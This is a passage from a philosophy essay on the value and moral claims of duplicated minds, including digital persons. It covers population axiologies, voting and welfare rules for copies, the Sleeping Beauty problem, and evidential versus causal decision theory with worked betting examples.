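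Some population axiologies depend on how many lives there are, so it would be awkward for them if the orbiting system and its robots had no right number of subjects. Suppose the experiences in the system have a total welfare of 900, and each subject has its own life. A critical-level view that subtracts 5 for each life values the system at 895 if it contains one life and −105 if it contains 201. On the total view, its value is 900 either way. With a better theory of identity, the stranger in Anna's case might at least have known how many lives to count. If Schwitzgebel and Nelson are right, the orbiting system may have no correct number of lives for a theory to identify.

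### What a second copy is worth

Someone can accept Duplication and still think the second experience is worth less than the first. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Wei Dai raises the question with a choice about survival. Suppose we are all living in a simulation, and 99 other computers are running exact copies of it. The organisation that pays for the computers is nearly out of money and lets you choose what to do. It doesn't matter which of you it asks, since your copies will all choose as you do.

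- In option A, one copy of the simulation keeps running and the other 99 stop.
- In option B, the organisation gambles. It has a 1 per cent chance of winning enough to keep all 100 running, and otherwise they all stop.

Each copy has a 1 per cent chance of survival in both options, but only A guarantees that some copy survives. Dai prefers A and guesses that most people would. He calls the intuition behind this "identical copy immortality", meaning that losing the other copies isn't much of a loss as long as one lives on. In a later comment he asks whether the preference comes entirely from a partial belief in Unification, or also from a separate ethical view that two identical streams of experience aren't worth twice as much as one.

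Such a view could rest on the value of variety. *Population ethics and the value of variety* compares ten equally happy people who are exactly alike with ten equally happy people who are all different, and suggests that the second group seems more valuable. In *The Saturation View*, MacAskill (2026), in collaboration with Christian Tarsney, develops this idea into a population axiology on which lives add less value the more similar lives there are. His main target is what he calls the Monoculture Recommendation, which follows from many axiologies. It says that the best use of a fixed stock of resources is to fill the world with replicas of the few kinds of life that produce the most value per unit of resources.

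MacAskill thinks a second blissful life adds almost as much value as the first, whether it is exactly the same or differs only in the shade of some background object. His view doesn't depend on any theory about when two experiences are really one.

Let the future of one copy of Dai's simulation be worth 100. To represent the value of variety, suppose, for illustration, that each further copy adds 1 per cent less than the one before. The last two columns include a variation from a commenter on Dai's post, who imagines that somebody richer is running another 50 copies that are certain to continue.

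| View | A | B | A, with 50 safe copies | B, with 50 safe copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view, with Duplication | 100 | 100 | 5,100 | 5,100 |
| Each copy adds 1 per cent less | 100 | 63 | 4,010 | 3,988 |
| Unification | 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

On the total view, A and B are equally good with or without the safe copies. On Unification, A is a hundred times better than B at first, but the choice doesn't matter once the safe copies exist. The commenter thinks indifference looks more reasonable in this version, and adds that copies of us surely exist somewhere in a large enough universe anyway. To test his indifference, he considers turning off all the servers and spending the money on a good time, and finds he would still prefer either A or B. This fits the total view, on which switching everything off loses 100. On Unification, it loses nothing if the safe copies exist, since every experience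 in the simulation will still occur.

Preferring A in the original case doesn't show much about the value of copies. Someone who is almost sure that copies add up, but gives Unification a 1 per cent chance, could value A at 100 and B at 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1 = 99.01. She would prefer A because it is as good as B if copies add up and much better if they don't.

She might also choose A just to make sure that humanity survives. Suppose the computers were running 100 equally happy worlds with entirely different histories. Many people would still rather save one for certain than take a 1 per cent chance of saving them all, even though none is a copy.

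Another commenter attributes the preference for A to risk aversion. Dai's defenders reply that we dislike gambling with money because the hundredth pound is worth less to us than the first, so risk aversion about copies would need a similar explanation.

A case from the same discussion isolates variety better. There are nine identical copies of Bob and one Alice, all equally happy, and eight of the ten have to die. It seems clearly better to keep Alice and one Bob than to keep two Bobs. If the value of copies simply adds up, both pairs are worth the same. But even a very slight preference for variety would break the tie, so the case doesn't show that the second Bob is worth much less than Alice. A better test would be how much less happy Alice could be before we would rather keep a second Bob, but most people probably have no clear intuition about that.

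Forethought, which published MacAskill's work, lists as an advantage of the Saturation View that it limits the total value a world can have, so no tiny chance of a vast population can outweigh everything else. A drawback of valuing variety is that, if similar lives add less and less value, the value of creating someone can depend on how many people like her live in distant galaxies. The average view has a similar problem, because it makes the value of creating someone depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, although here only lives that resemble hers are relevant.

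### Pleasure and pain

Discounting copies seems more attractive when they are happy than when they are suffering. A universe full of identical blissful minds sounds dull, but if those minds were in agony it would sound appalling, and their being identical would not make it sound any better.

Ben Bramble defends a related view about single lives, that purely repetitious pleasures add nothing to how well a life goes. *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* (2019) argues that he faces a dilemma. If he treats pains differently from pleasures, he must accept an implausible asymmetry between them and implausible claims about how to make a life go as well as possible. If he treats them alike, he must accept that a life of eternal pleasure can be just as good as a life of eternal suffering.

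We can see how the second result might arise by comparing two lives. In one, an hour of bliss repeats forever except for a single hour of pain. In the other, the hour of pain repeats forever except for a single hour of bliss. If repetition adds nothing, each life contains one hour of bliss and one hour of pain that count, so the lives are equally good. The same problem arises when the duplicates are different people. If exact copies add nothing, a world with a million identical happy people and one sufferer is just as good as a world with a million identical sufferers and one happy person. Unification has this implication too. MacAskill avoids it, at least when there are few copies, because on his view a copy adds almost as much value as the original.

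A version of Dai's choice helps to separate these attitudes. Suppose every copy of the simulation contains only misery, worth −100, and we must choose between keeping one copy for certain and taking a 1 per cent chance of keeping all 100. On the total view, the options are equally good, since both have an expected value of −100. On Unification, the gamble is much better, because it will probably end the misery, and if it doesn't, the 100 copies are no worse than one. The gamble is also better, at −63, if each further copy of the pain counts 1 per cent less than the one before. But someone who is only averse to risk will keep the one copy to avoid the chance of a hundred miserable worlds. A person who keeps one copy for certain in both versions is therefore probably moved by caution rather than by a low opinion of copies.

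We could value variety without discounting anyone's pain by counting the welfare of every copy in full and adding a bonus for the range of good lives the world contains. If the bonus for having our history continue at all is 20, then A is worth 120 in Dai's original case, while B is worth 0.01 × (10,000 + 20) = 100.2. Miserable copies bring no bonus, so a hundred of them are a hundred times as bad as one. Treating pleasure and pain differently in this way isn't arbitrary, because people can admire a world for containing many kinds of happiness, but it would be perverse to admire one for its many kinds of torture. However, if there is any limit to the bonus, enough identical happy people will still outweigh any amount of variety, so a weaker form of the Monoculture Recommendation would return in a world with enough resources.

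### Claims that copying creates

Outside thought experiments, duplicates wouldn't stay exact for long. In the draft *Strange Intelligence*, Schwitzgebel (2026) imagines artificial persons who deserve the same rights as humans and can divide and merge whenever they like. He calls them "fission-fusion monsters" by analogy with Nozick's utility monster, but they challenge theories of individual rights rather than utilitarianism, because such theories require stable individuals to hold the rights.

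Schwitzgebel's main character, Shriya, is an AI person who makes a duplicate of herself. If the duplicate dies the next day, her death seems much less tragic than an ordinary one. As the two lead different lives, one working in a laboratory and the other raising a child at home, the death of either becomes a greater loss. One explanation is that the loss depends on how much the dead person differed from whoever is left. But Schwitzgebel also imagines duplicates who separated twenty years ago and have lived almost identical lives ever since, perhaps in parallel virtual worlds. The death of one might still be much like an ordinary death, because her husband loved her in particular and not somebody just like her.

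The duplicate also seems to deserve the rights that Shriya has, including rescue, health care and free speech, and probably half of Shriya's money. Voting rights are harder to settle, and Schwitzgebel imagines a rich AI person who makes a million duplicates just in time to register them for an election. An eighteen-year waiting period seems excessive for people who are already adults, and a seven-year one would only delay the chaos by a few elections. The million might also apply for unemployment benefits and college places. He thinks we would have to either risk chaos or treat them worse than they seem to deserve. Letting each person divide only once a year wouldn't help much, since a population that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years. He suggests designing AI persons so that reproduction takes them as much time and as many resources as it takes us, though they might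 find this needlessly restrictive.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) had already described the economic side of the problem. Software is quick and cheap to copy, so conscious programs could soon outnumber humans. If they have an equal claim to a basic income, they could exhaust the budget. A fund that pays a thousand people £1,000 a month can pay a million only £1 each. Sharing the money so that everyone benefits equally would be no better for humans, because the same sum might support a digital mind for a year and a human for a day.

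*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ways of outweighing human interests. They define a "super-beneficiary" as a single being that is better than any human at turning resources into its own well-being, but then list rapid reproduction as a way of becoming one. If a million copies each need a little electricity, none of them has an unusually strong claim, and they outweigh human interests only because there are so many of them. Someone who refuses to add up small claims against a large one could therefore reject the copies' claim to priority, but not that of a single being with an enormous capacity for happiness.

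Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what we would do if humans could reproduce the way digital minds can. If people could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste, societies would probably limit births, or require parents to post a bond to cover their children's needs. If people could make exact duplicates of themselves, constitutions would change to stop the rich from winning elections with "voting-clones", perhaps by making the creator share a single vote with the copies. They think similar rules might be acceptable for digital minds. They also note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original.

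Making duplicates share one person's allotment is easier to defend for votes than for aid. If a person made a million duplicates with her own opinions and each had a full vote, she would multiply her influence over a common decision. Dividing her vote among them deprives them of nothing she had a right to give. But if they each get a millionth of a food ration, they all starve. Unification couldn't justify dividing the ration either, because the duplicates have separate experiences as soon as their lives differ. Requiring a bond is fairer, since the person who decides to make the copies pays for them.

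A shared vote also becomes less fair with time. Twenty years after Shriya divides, the scientist and the homemaker may disagree about everything, and it would be hard to justify to either of them that she has only half a vote because of what they once had in common. A rule could let a duplicate's share grow towards a full vote as she becomes more independent, but beings who can merge again could exploit it. A million duplicates could live apart long enough to earn their votes, cast them, and merge into one person the next day, leaving no duplicates to support.

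## Whether copies multiply the stakes of a decision

A million new duplicates would all vote the same way, and each could work this out before she voted. Should each duplicate choose as if she were casting one vote, which would rarely decide an election, or a million, which might? The thousand Annas in their separate clinics face the same question about saving their money.

Exact duplicates have the same beliefs, desires and way of making decisions, so an Anna who felt more tempted to spend than the others would not be their duplicate. If their surroundings match too, only chance could lead one Anna to save while another spends. This might happen if each tossed her own coin, but as Armstrong notes, duplicates who choose at random still choose with the same probabilities.

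So each Anna knows that the others will save if she does, although nothing she does in her clinic can cause them to. Under *causal decision theory*, she should judge an act by its likely effects. Under *evidential decision theory*, she should judge it by how good an outcome she would expect if she learned that she had done it. On the causal theory, an Anna who adds up benefits has 2 units at stake, the difference between 12 for saving and 10 for spending. On the evidential theory, she has 2,000 at stake, provided that she cares about the other Annas' successors as much as her own.

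Here the multiplication doesn't affect what she should do, since saving is better either way. It does affect the choice facing Lefty and Righty, who could each take 4 units or give the other 6. If they are still exact duplicates when they choose, each can be sure the other will do what he does. On the evidential theory, Lefty should give even if he is entirely selfish, because he can expect 6 if he gives and 4 if he takes. On the causal theory, a selfish Lefty should still take the 4.

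The number of copies can also affect a decision when an agent doesn't know how many there are.

### Sleeping Beauty

Philosophers usually discuss this uncertainty through the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga described in 2000. *Inference for Multiple and Conditional Observers* (2024) credits the problem's name to Robert Stalnaker and an earlier version to Arnold Zuboff, the defender of Unification.

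Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and Tuesday, giving her the amnesia drug in between. When she wakes, she can't tell which day it is or how the coin landed. How confident should she be that it landed heads?

*Halfers* say one half, because on Sunday she gave heads a probability of one half and already knew that she would wake up, so waking up tells her nothing about the coin. *Thirders* say one third, because she might be waking on Monday after heads, on Monday after tails, or on Tuesday after tails, and she can't tell these apart. In a thousand runs of the experiment, there would be about 500 awakenings after heads and 1,000 after tails. But these frequencies don't settle the matter, because heads would still come up in about half of the experiments.

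It also seems that if Beauty learns that it is Monday, she should give heads a probability of one half, since the experimenters could wait until Monday night to toss the coin and a fair coin favours neither side. But Armstrong notes that under the standard rule for updating beliefs, she can't say one half both before and after learning the day. If she begins as a halfer and divides the probability of tails equally between Monday and Tuesday, ruling out Tuesday raises the probability of heads to two thirds. If she begins as a thirder, it rises to one half.

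The halfer answer follows from a more general rule, the *self-sampling assumption*, under which we keep the ordinary probability of each possible world and treat ourselves as a random observer within it. The thirder answer follows from the *self-indication assumption*, under which we treat ourselves as a random member of all the observers there might be, and so give more weight to worlds with more observers in our position.

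### The price of a coupon

Armstrong thinks Beauty can decide what to do without deciding what to believe. Suppose that every time she wakes, a machine offers to sell her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and she must decide how much to pay for it. He specifies a machine without feelings because an altruist would otherwise have to consider the seller's profits.

Suppose first that Beauty cares only about a cause, such as a charity that gets all her winnings. On Sunday she can foresee that tails will bring two offers, and that she will accept both or neither because she won't be able to tell them apart. If the price is *x* pounds, the charity gains 2(1 − *x*) after tails and loses *x* after heads. The expected gain is

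½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½*x* = 1 − 3*x*/2

This is positive if the price is below £2/3, or about 67p. Armstrong's first principle, *anthropic diachronic consistency*, is that an agent can commit to a later decision unless she will have forgotten the commitment or changed her preferences by then. Beauty wants to help the same charity on all three days, so on Sunday she can commit to paying any price below £2/3.

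An altruist who adds up welfare will pay the same price, because a gain for both awakened Beauties is twice as good for her as a gain for one. A copy-altruist who adds up her copies' gains will also pay it, even if she cares about nobody else. But a copy-altruist who *averages* her copies' gains counts the gain after tails as 1 − *x*, however many of them receive it. Her expected gain is ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x* = ½ − *x*, so she will pay at most 50p.

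In another version of the problem, a machine creates one person after heads and two after tails, so nobody exists on Sunday to make a commitment. Armstrong's second principle, *irrelevant outside details*, is that how agents came to face a problem doesn't matter if the agents, choices, outcomes and probabilities are the same. To support it, he imagines that Beauty has also forgotten everything before Monday, and that someone offers to restore those memories for a fee while she decides. Nothing she could remember would help her, so she shouldn't pay. If the principle is right, the newly created people should pay the same prices that Beauty would choose on Sunday in the original problem.

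Selfish copies are harder to deal with because each wants the gains for herself, so they share no preference. The two people the machine might create are Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. After heads, it creates one of them at random. A "physically" selfish Sleeping Beauty cares only about Sleeping Beauty, and a world without her has no value for her. A "psychologically" selfish Sleeping Beauty cares only about herself if both exist, but after heads she cares about whichever of them exists, since the two are psychologically identical. Armstrong's table gives the utility of buying at price *x* from Sleeping Beauty's point of view. The probabilities and the last three rows are added here.

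| | Probability | Total | Average | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, Snow White exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* | 0 | −*x* |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2*x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |
| Expected utility | | 1 − 3*x*/2 | 1/2 − *x* | 1/2 − 3*x*/4 | 1/2 − *x* |
| Highest price | | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
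| Principle | | Consistency and outside details | Consistency and outside details | Inside details | Inside details |

The results for selfish agents depend on a third principle, *irrelevant inside details*, under which two situations call for the same decision if they have the same setup, the same possible linked decisions and the same utilities for each agent. The psychologically selfish agent has the same utilities as the averager, so she pays up to 50p. The physically selfish agent's expected utility is always half of the total altruist's, and halving every utility doesn't change what someone should do, so she pays up to £2/3.

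A causal theorist could reject this principle because it assumes that selfish agents should take the link between their decisions into account. Armstrong answers that all selfish agents would want everyone to follow it. But someone can want everyone to follow a rule and still do better by breaking it.

The physically selfish agent doesn't need the principle. Sleeping Beauty was certain to exist if the coin landed tails but had only an even chance of existing if it landed heads, so given that she exists, tails is twice as likely as heads. She therefore has a two-thirds chance of winning £1, and £2/3 is a fair price even if she ignores Snow White.

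The psychologically selfish agent's price is harder to defend, because she has to be indifferent to Snow White when they both exist, yet count Snow White's loss as her own in a world without Sleeping Beauty. Armstrong doubts that selfishness is a stable concept, because selfish agents who could change their definition of it would have a motive to do so.

An averager's price also depends on whose welfare she includes. If she cares about *N* other people as well as her copies, buying the coupon raises the average by 2(1 − *x*)/(2 + *N*) after tails and lowers it by *x*/(1 + *N*) after heads. The highest price she should pay makes these equal:

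2(1 − *x*)(1 + *N*) = *x*(2 + *N*), so *x* = 2(1 + *N*)/(4 + 3*N*)

She pays up to 50p if there is nobody else to consider, about 57p if there is one other person, and about 65p if there are ten. The limit approaches £2/3 as *N* grows. An averager who includes everyone on Earth therefore bets almost the same way as someone who adds up welfare, just as the average view behaves more like a critical-level view when the background population is large. Halfers face a similar difficulty, because their credences can depend on which observers they imagine themselves to be drawn from, and there is often no obvious choice.

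### Counting the copies twice

Thirders and evidential theorists each have a way of giving extra weight to tails because it brings a second awakening. A Beauty who is both can give it too much weight. Suppose she is a copy-altruist who adds up gains. As a thirder, she thinks tails has a probability of two thirds. As an evidential theorist, she also thinks that if it is tails, her other self will buy a coupon whenever she does. She calculates the expected gain as

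⅔ × 2(1 − *x*) − ⅓*x* = 4/3 − 5*x*/3

So she is willing to pay up to 80p. At a price of 75p, she expects to gain about 8p. But over a thousand experiments, she would lose 75p about 500 times and gain 50p about 500 times, for a net loss of about £125. Her estimate is wrong because she counts the second awakening twice, once in her credence and again in her winnings.

| | Causal theory | Evidential theory |
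|---|---|---|
| Halfer | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Thirder | 2/3 | 4/5 |

The causal halfer makes the opposite mistake by ignoring the second awakening. She would refuse a coupon at 60p, although buying it at every awakening would earn an average of 10p per experiment. The evidential halfer and the causal thirder both pay the price that Beauty would choose on Sunday, so nobody could tell them apart by their bets.

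Briggs (2010) examined these combinations in *Putting a Value on Beauty* using *Dutch books*, sets of bets that someone is willing to accept one at a time, even knowing the whole scheme, although together they guarantee a loss. Christopher Hitchcock had already proposed one against halfers. His bookie sleeps and wakes whenever Beauty does, so that the bookie never knows more than she does. Developing a point by Frank Arntzenius, Briggs argued that this book works only if the halfer is also a causal theorist, and constructed another against evidential thirders. Each bet below includes a small bonus so that Beauty will want to accept it.

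| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchcock's Sunday bet | −$14.80 | +$15.10 |
| Hitchcock's bet at each awakening | +$10.10 | −$9.90 |
| Total | −$4.70 | −$4.70 |
| Briggs's Sunday bet | +$15.20 | −$14.90 |
| Briggs's bet at each awakening | −$19.90 | +$5.10 |
| Total | −$4.70 | −$4.70 |

On waking, a causal halfer values Hitchcock's second bet at 10 cents, but an evidential halfer refuses it because she expects to lose $19.80 if the coin landed tails. An evidential thirder accepts Briggs's second bet because she thinks she has a one-in-three chance of losing $19.90 and a two-in-three chance of winning $10.20. Briggs also proved that, given some background assumptions, causal thirders and evidential halfers are safe from Dutch books, and concluded that causal theorists should be thirders and evidential theorists should be halfers.

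*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfer position by arguing that causal decision theory isn't suitable for Beauty's problem. Vincent Conitzer shows in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) that in "additive" problems, which include typical Dutch books, a thirder who uses causal decision theory always maximises her overall expected payout, while a halfer who uses it sometimes doesn't. Armstrong objects that Dutch book arguments rest on hidden assumptions about how much the copies care about one another. If Monday's Beauty doesn't care what Tuesday's Beauty loses, a combined loss of $4.70 isn't a loss to either of them.

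*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends the evidential thirder. It argues that she doesn't have to lose money if she can make a commitment on Sunday, because she can see then that the two bets together are bad and commit to refusing the second. If she makes no commitment, the post argues, she should accept the second bet when she wakes, since she now thinks tails more likely and her choice still settles what her other self does. The Sunday calculation gives equal weight to a world that may not exist. The post also objects to choosing beliefs to suit a decision theory, because someone who became slightly more confident in evidential theory, or slightly less altruistic, would then have to change her beliefs about how the coin landed.

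This objection seems right to me, but it doesn't justify the purchase at 75p. Whatever Beauty believes about the coin, she can still ask which rule for buying coupons would do best, as judged before the experiment. Decision theorists call this *updateless* reasoning, and Armstrong describes his own theory as a version of it for copies. Such reasoning can be hard to accept when it requires someone to sacrifice something for a possibility she now knows to be false. But Beauty doesn't know how the coin landed, and her Sunday, Monday and Tuesday selves all want the same thing. If following a rule would make them all poorer on average, it's hard to see for whose sake she should follow it.

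Double-counting can occur without amnesia. Paul Christiano, whom the post quotes, imagines a calculator that is right 99 per cent of the time. He initially gives a mathematical statement an even chance of being true, and the calculator says that it is. He thinks he should bet as if the chance were now 99 per cent. Suppose a hundred of his copies use such calculators, each copy cares about all the others, and exactly one calculator is wrong. Any copy whose calculator says "true" can win £1 if the statement is true, but will lose £999 if it is false. If it is true, 99 copies will win £1 each, and if it is false, one will lose £999. A copy who has updated to 99 per cent and then adds up the linked bets gets

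0.99 × £99 − 0.01 × £999 = £88.02

Before anyone used a calculator, the group's expected result was ½ × £99 − ½ × £999, a loss of £450. More copies would see "true" if it were correct, and the copies who see it have already used that fact to judge how likely it is to be correct. They shouldn't use it again to multiply their winnings.

### Very large universes and the end of the world

Nick Bostrom's *Presumptuous Philosopher* is a case where the thirder's rule seems absurd. Physicists know that the universe contains either a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion, and nothing in physics favours either number. They are about to test which is right. A philosopher tells them that the larger universe is almost certainly real, because it contains a trillion trillion times as many observers, and he offers to bet at those odds.

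Armstrong asks how much the philosopher cares about other philosophers like him. Suppose there is one in the small universe and a trillion trillion in the large one, all offering the same bet. If the philosopher adds up everyone's welfare, his odds are reasonable, because a trillion trillion philosophers will win if he is right and only one will lose if he is wrong. He can accept these odds while believing the two universes are equally likely. Armstrong says a selfish philosopher will bet at even odds, since he gains from only one winning bet however many others there are.

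That is true of a psychologically selfish philosopher, but not of a physically selfish one. Suppose each of the philosophers in the large universe had the same tiny chance of being the one in the small universe. A philosopher who cares only about himself knows that he exists, and his existence was a trillion trillion times more likely if the universe is large. He will therefore offer the same enormous odds as the altruist, even though he doesn't care about anyone else's winnings, so he faces the original paradox.

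The *Doomsday argument* goes in the opposite direction, implying that humanity will probably die out sooner than we would otherwise expect. On the self-sampling assumption, we are more likely to find ourselves among the humans who have lived so far if few more will ever live than if a great many will. On the self-indication assumption, the greater number of observers in a long future cancels this effect.

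Armstrong reproduces the argument as a choice between coupons. Suppose an event X, with probability *p*, would ensure humanity's survival, so that *M* people ever live. Without X, only *m* people ever live. Event Y has the same probability but has nothing to do with survival. An agent who averages over everyone who ever lives can choose a coupon that pays £1 if X happens or one that pays £1 if Y happens.

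- The coupon on X is worth *p*/*M*, because it pays only if the population is large.
- The coupon on Y is worth *p*[*p*/*M* + (1 − *p*)/*m*], because it may pay when the population is small.

If *p* is one half and *M* is a thousand times *m*, the coupon on Y is worth about 500 times as much to her, because a pound makes a larger difference to the average when fewer people exist. She gives survival an even chance, but an onlooker might think she was almost sure of extinction. Someone who adds up welfare would value the two coupons equally.

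The example explains how an averager could seem to fear doom without expecting it. It doesn't refute someone who sincerely accepts the self-sampling assumption and wants to know how long humanity will last. The physicists might also want to know which universe they live in, even if they never bet on it.

### The Evidentialist's Wager

*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea of linked decisions to altruists who aren't sure which decision theory is correct. In its *Moral Newcomb* problem, box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and box B contains either ten doses or none. You can take both boxes or only B. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time put ten doses in B if she predicted that you would take only B, and otherwise left it empty.

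Under causal decision theory, you should take both boxes, because your choice can't change what is in B and taking both always saves one more life. Under evidential decision theory, you should take only B, because you can then expect to save 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives, compared with 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1 if you take both. The difference between the two choices is therefore 8.8 lives under evidential theory and one life under causal theory.

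If you are 99 per cent confident in causal theory, weighting the stakes by your confidence gives 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 lives in favour of taking both boxes and 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 in favour of taking one. But if other agents like you face the same problem, your taking one box is evidence that they will too, and that many more people will be cured. This multiplies the stakes on evidential theory but not on causal theory. The weighting favours taking one box once the evidential stakes are more than 11.25 times as large, and eleven exact duplicates are enough for that.

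The other agents don't have to be duplicates. If your choice made each of them only one percentage point more likely to take one box, 1,025 of them would be enough to make you indifferent. MacAskill and colleagues think the real number could be far higher, citing Bostrom's estimate that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. They conclude that altruists should usually follow evidential theory even if they think it is probably false. This also applies to an altruist who averages over a fixed population, because averaging reduces the gains and the one life at stake on causal theory by the same proportion.

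The Wager assumes that it is rational to hedge between decision theories. In one of MacAskill and colleagues' examples, box B is transparent and contains only a stick of gum, while box A contains a million doses if the predictor expected you to leave the gum. Many people who would normally take both boxes might hesitate here. But their hesitation may show only that they aren't certain of causal decision theory, not that they should weight theories by confidence. Someone who hedges between decision theories also needs a theory of how to hedge, and she might be uncertain about that theory too. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and leave the question of hedging open.

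"The Evidentialist's Wager" has a good answer to the worry that stakes on different theories aren't comparable. Evidential and causal theorists can agree about how good it is to save a life and disagree only about which probabilities to use. But links between agents don't always raise the stakes on evidential theory. Suppose you can give $10,000 to charity for certain by taking both boxes, or probably $20,000 by taking one. Your evil twin has the same choice with half the money, and he gives it to a cause that undoes your good work dollar for dollar. On evidential theory, the advantage of taking one box then falls from $9,600 to $4,800, which is less than the $10,000 at stake on causal theory.

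Still, a vast number of linked agents could make even a very small confidence in evidential theory decisive. Someone who gave the theory one chance in a billion would need about 11 billion agents with links of one percentage point, a small fraction of 10¹⁶. If the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many of your duplicates, any confidence above zero might be enough. To compare infinite worlds, MacAskill and colleagues use a rule that adds up expected value over larger and larger regions around the agent. They admit that this rule conflicts with a plausible principle, since moving people around in space can reverse its ranking even if no one's welfare changes.

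### The causal theorist's reply

A causal theorist will say the Wager confuses doing good with receiving good news. If you leave box A, one person goes without a cure, and nobody on a distant planet recovers because of it. Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar point about Beauty in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*. Suppose that each time a halfer wakes, she is offered a bet that wins $60 after heads and loses $40 after tails. An evidential theorist counts both losses after tails, calculates ½ × $60 − ½ × $80 = −$10, and refuses. Schwarz says this is only the "news value" of the bet. If today's bet has no effect on the other one, it raises Beauty's expected winnings by ½ × $60 − ½ × $40 = $10.

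David Lewis accused evidential theorists of managing the news, like an ostrich that avoids danger by not looking at it. Isaacs and Levinstein (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with Lewis that evidential decision theory is irrational but don't think Newcomb's problem proves it, since other theories also recommend taking one box. One of these is *functional decision theory*, on which an agent chooses as if she were determining the result of her decision procedure everywhere it occurs. If Anna accepted this theory, she wouldn't regard the other savings as mere news, because they would follow from the same reasoning as her own.

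The causal theorist's reply helps those who are already certain of causal theory, but the Wager is for people who aren't. To resist it, they have to reject hedging or have practically no confidence in any rival theory. *If we can find a problem where EDT clearly and irrevocably gives the wrong answer, we should not give it any credence* argues for the second option using a case called XOR Blackmail. An honest and accurate predictor sends you a letter asking for $1,000. She says she sent it because either your house has termites or you are going to pay, but not both. On evidential theory, you should pay, because paying would be strong evidence that your house has no termites, even though it wouldn't affect whether it does.

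This objection is serious for evidential theory but weaker against the Wager. MacAskill and colleagues point out that their argument also works for functional decision theory, under which you shouldn't pay the blackmailer. The critic therefore needs an argument against every theory on which linked decisions count.

### Agents who are only similar

The figure of 1,025 agents depends on a link of one percentage point between your choice and those of strangers, and it's hard to know whether such a link exists. Your choice is evidence about other people's choices only if you learn something new about people like you from making it. If you have known for years that you are inclined to take one box, you may learn almost nothing more about them by taking it. Some people may even tend to do the opposite of what you do. MacAskill and colleagues expect such people to be outnumbered, but add that if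 most agents were like this, evidential theory itself would favour taking both boxes. Whether the copies gave you more reason to take one box or both would then depend on a guess about distant strangers.

The problem of double-counting also returns when agents are similar rather than identical. The evidential halfer avoided it when her two awakenings were exactly alike. But in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017), Conitzer constructs a Dutch book that works against both evidential halfers and thirders when the two awakenings are symmetrical but not identical.

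Adding coloured rooms to the coupon case shows how this might happen. Suppose Beauty wakes on both days however the coin lands. After tails, she wakes once in a white room and once in a black one, in random order. After heads, she wakes once in a grey room and once in a room that is equally likely to be white or black. The machine offers its coupon only in white and black rooms. If she wakes in a white room, halfers and thirders can agree that the probability of tails is two thirds, because a white room was certain after tails but had only an even chance after heads. She has no reason to choose differently in a black room, so she may count the other coupon as linked to this one. If she does, she will again pay up to 80p, although the Sunday calculation still puts the limit at £2/3. A causal theorist will pay only up to £2/3 and avoid the loss.

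Updateless reasoning avoids it too, but someone still has to say which decisions are linked. Armstrong proposes that agents rely only on *self-confirming* links, which turn out to be true if both agents believe in them. Exact duplicates who believe they will choose alike will do so. But suppose each Beauty has an even chance of liking the coupon's colour, which makes it worth 5p more to her. At a price of 68p, a Beauty who assumed that both would choose alike would buy if she liked the colour and refuse if she didn't, so the two could choose differently. Below £2/3, both can rely on the assumption because they would buy whether they liked the colour or not.

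Agents who differ more may also disagree about which link to adopt. Each of the thousand Annas can expect the others to split any benefits of cooperation exactly as she would. People who merely resemble her might want a larger share, and since they can't communicate, they can't negotiate. Armstrong's theory assumes they have already agreed on a fair division.

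## Whether concern for successors becomes impartial concern

Having a million successors or copies to care about doesn't make an agent impartial. Armstrong's coupon example shows that an agent who cares only about her copies can make the same bets as someone who cares about everybody. She could still be indifferent to whether her neighbour starves. Her concern might spread to other people if her links to her own future turned out to be weak, if she had to choose without knowing who she was, or if her love for her children extended to later generations.

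### Distant selves and other people

Parfit imagines a community of people who divide like amoebae. The first is Eve, and the fiftieth is Quinquagesima. Overlapping chains of memory and intention join them, so Eve is continuous with Quinquagesima. But Quinquagesima remembers nothing of Eve's life and has none of the traits that distinguished Eve from her neighbours. She has inherited only general abilities, such as swimming, and factual knowledge, such as how people in her community reproduce.

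Parfit argues that direct connections matter as well as continuity. If only continuity mattered, Eve should care about Quinquagesima as much as about the two people she will divide into. Suppose you learned that in two days you would remember nothing that happened before tomorrow. Your memory would still be continuous, since tomorrow you will remember today, but you would probably be very upset.

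Connections also weaken within an ordinary life. Parfit concludes that a rational person needn't care equally about every part of her future. If connectedness is one of her reasons for caring about herself, she can care less about a day of pain in forty years than about the same pain tomorrow. This discount is for weaker connections rather than for time itself, so it makes little difference over the next few months. In *Personal Identity and Rationality*, Parfit (1982) based this conclusion on the principle that it isn't irrational to think a relation less important when it holds to a lesser degree. He later agreed with Shelly Kagan that this argument begs the question, because an opponent could say that connectedness in ordinary lives is an exception to the principle.

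An opponent could also say that all of Anna's future is equally hers. Parfit replies that his cousins are as much his relatives as his children are, but if he leaves his money to his relatives, his cousins can't demand equal shares.

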